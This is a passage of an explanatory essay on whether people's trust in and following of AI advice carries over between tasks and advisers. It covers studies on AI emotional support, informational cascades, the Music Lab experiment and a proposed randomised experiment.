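Some of this carry-over may come from people who always give high estimates. The increase was 4.3 points in an analysis that ignored differences between people, and 3.0 points in one that gave each person a separate baseline. Even 3.0 may be too high, because the method assumes that a person's baseline is unrelated to her estimate after the previous task. Someone who generally trusts AI is likely to give high estimates both times.

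The random task order provides better evidence. People had higher expectations at the start of a task if the AI had been more accurate in the previous one, as long as the analysis did not adjust for what they had come to believe about the AI. A stable trait can't explain this, because chance determined which task came first.

A person who has never seen an AI plan a trip could sensibly use its performance on grammar as a clue, though Biswas and colleagues consider it irrational to carry beliefs over between unrelated tasks. The clue was misleading here only because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. People also carried their beliefs between tasks done by the same AI, so the result doesn't show that trust spreads to a different adviser.

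### Choosing an AI again

Some of the clearest evidence that one experience with AI affects later choices comes from research on emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to recall a significant emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of these partners for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in another.

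Afterwards, participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger about their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked with an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked with a person. The number of participants in each group shows what they had preferred beforehand:

| Partner in the conversation | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI after |
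|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The final gap between the two groups' preferences was about 25 percentage points, but 5 or 6 of those points already existed, so the gap grew by about 19 points. Although assignment was mostly random, the researchers excluded many more people from the human group, often because of technical problems or partners who dropped out.

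Most of that change seems to come from people who talked with a human and then became more willing to do so again. But everyone who answered both questions had a conversation, and the human option changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger". The new wording could have shifted everyone's answers in the same direction, so it's unclear exactly how much each kind of conversation contributed.

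Learning could explain much of the effect. After talking with the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After talking with a stranger, they rated the person 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected. A wish to be consistent with their own choice can't explain the effect, because people also moved towards a partner they had not chosen.

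Their original choice did affect how they experienced the conversation, since people rated the AI as a better partner than a human only if they had chosen an AI. A language model rated the AI's replies as no more empathic with these people than with those who had wanted a human.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both an AI and a human.

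| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who could talk about anything moved towards AI almost as much as those with personal topics, although according to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. Only about 10 per cent of the open-topic group's conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43 per cent in the personal group. A few personal conversations may have been enough to shift preferences, or open-ended conversations may have changed them in some other way. The fall in the share of the open-topic group choosing a human was not clearly different from the change in the non-personal group.

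People in the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, but they became no more likely to choose an AI for personal issues, which is evidence against a general tendency to turn to AI. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, so the results may not apply to people who use a chatbot less regularly.

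In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that AI support is path-dependent because good experiences raise people's opinion of it and its constant availability makes human support seem harder to get. The 28-day trial supports the claim that conversations can change stated preferences, but Shi and colleagues leave open whether people who reported a new preference also changed whom they turned to for support.

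These experiments also measure whom people would turn to, not whether they follow the advice they get. Someone could confide in a chatbot regularly and still ignore its advice. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, found that preferences and reliance can differ. They told participants that an expert, an algorithm or both had chosen the information an AI used for its predictions. Participants who could pick a version preferred the one that used both. But when the researchers assigned versions at random, participants relied on all three about equally.

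Preferences for AI advisers can also change with the task. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants read responses from several advisers and then chose advisers for new tasks. For these tasks, they put more weight on whether an adviser had recommended the decision they favoured, and less on whether it shared their reasoning.

### People who follow more than others

Some people may be more willing than others to follow suggestions. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants first filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation. For each additional point on its five-point scale, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy at the start of a task were about 8 percentage points higher on average. People with higher scores also let the AI answer more often.

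The experiment can't have caused these differences, because the questionnaire came first. But a person's score may reflect years of good or bad experience with machines, so the differences aren't necessarily innate or permanent.

Other evidence suggests that whether people follow a suggestion depends heavily on the situation. Kornowicz and Thommes found that people were more likely to rely on an AI for medical questions than for football results. In the Swiss replication of Asch's experiment, openness was the only personality trait clearly linked to conformity. A person may therefore follow suggestions more often than other people do on average, but still ignore most suggestions about football.

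Records of what people did, no matter how long, may not be enough to distinguish a stable trait from a growing tendency to follow. To see why, suppose everyone in Heckman's urn example starts with one ball of each colour, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. As before, someone who has drawn red once (followed a suggestion) has a two-in-three chance of drawing it again.

Now suppose that nobody ever changes, but that people's personal rates of following are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Half of all suggestions succeed, and the chance that a randomly chosen person follows two in a row is one in three (the average of *p*² over all rates *p*). Among people who have followed one suggestion, the chance of following the next is therefore

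(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

the same as with the urns. The two groups would produce every longer sequence of choices equally often too. Only an intervention could tell them apart. Making people follow a few suggestions would add red balls to their urns and raise their later rate of following, but it would do nothing to people whose rates are fixed.

### How a crowd can lock in

Everyone in a crowd can also end up following the same recommendation even if nobody has become more inclined to follow recommendations. In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described one way this can happen, which they called an informational cascade.

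Suppose there are two new chatbots, A and B, and A is better. Each person tries both briefly, and A seems better in 70 per cent of these trials. People then choose a chatbot in turn, seeing what everyone before them chose but not how those people's trials went.

The first person chooses the chatbot that did better in her trial. The second can work out how the first person's trial went. If her own trial disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and she goes with her own. Now suppose that the first two people both choose B. The third person knows that two trials favoured B, so even if hers favoured A, the odds that B is better are

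(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3,

which is a probability of 70 per cent. She chooses B. The fourth person learns nothing from this choice, because the third would have chosen B whatever her own trial showed. She therefore faces the same evidence as the third person did and also chooses B, and so does everyone after her.

The chance that the first two trials both favour the worse chatbot is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, and the chance that both favour the better one is 49 per cent. Otherwise the first two choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the worse chatbot with probability

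0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16 per cent,

even though about 70 per cent of people's own trials favoured the better one. Each person chooses only once and weighs the evidence in the same way, so past following can't have changed anyone's willingness to follow.

The Music Lab experiment showed how early choices can affect later ones in a real crowd (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

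Popular songs became more popular in these worlds than among people who chose independently, and the successful songs varied from world to world. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among independent listeners, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

The worlds began with the same songs and similar people, but they diverged because small differences in early downloads changed what later visitors saw. This path dependence in the crowd's choices can occur without any listener becoming easier to influence. Likewise, if more and more people choose a chatbot that others recommend, that isn't evidence that following recommendations has made them more compliant.

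### An experiment on following itself

To test whether following one adviser makes people follow another, researchers would need to randomly vary how often people follow the first. Participants could answer ten questions with suggestions from one adviser and see the correct answers afterwards. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the answer box would already contain the suggestion, which should lead more of them to accept it. Everyone would then do a different task with a new adviser, and researchers would compare how often the two groups switched to the new adviser's answers.

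Both groups would have seen the same suggestions and results, so what they had learned about the first adviser's accuracy should not explain a difference in switching. Filling in the answer box is better than ordering people to accept the suggestions, because someone who follows an order need not conclude that she is the kind of person who takes advice.

Suppose people with the filled-in box follow eight of the ten early suggestions on average and the others follow five. If they later switch to the new adviser's answer in 43 and 40 per cent of disagreements, the estimated effect of each additional suggestion followed is

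(43 − 40) / (8 − 5) = 1 percentage point.

This calculation assumes that the filled-in box affects later switching only by making people follow more. If it also made them bored or careless, the estimate would be wrong. *To comply or not comply* describes a telephone experiment with a similar problem. The researchers first asked some people to answer 8 questions, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. The size of the first request determined whether people agreed to it, but being asked to answer 50 questions could also change how they felt about surveys.

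If each person faced one disagreement with the new adviser, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a difference between 40 and 45 per cent (with an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result). Recording several disagreements per person would reduce this number. Detecting an effect as large as the average foot-in-the-door effect would take only about 130 people in each group.

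In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned some of 300 people to receive AI advice on planning events. Getting the advice made people more confident in the AI and in themselves. But the researchers didn't randomise whether people followed the advice, or test whether the added confidence extended to a new adviser.

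The three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closer. It included new tasks in random order and showed everyone the AI's results, whether or not they had let it answer. A future version could introduce a different AI for each task and randomly encourage some people to let the first one answer more often.
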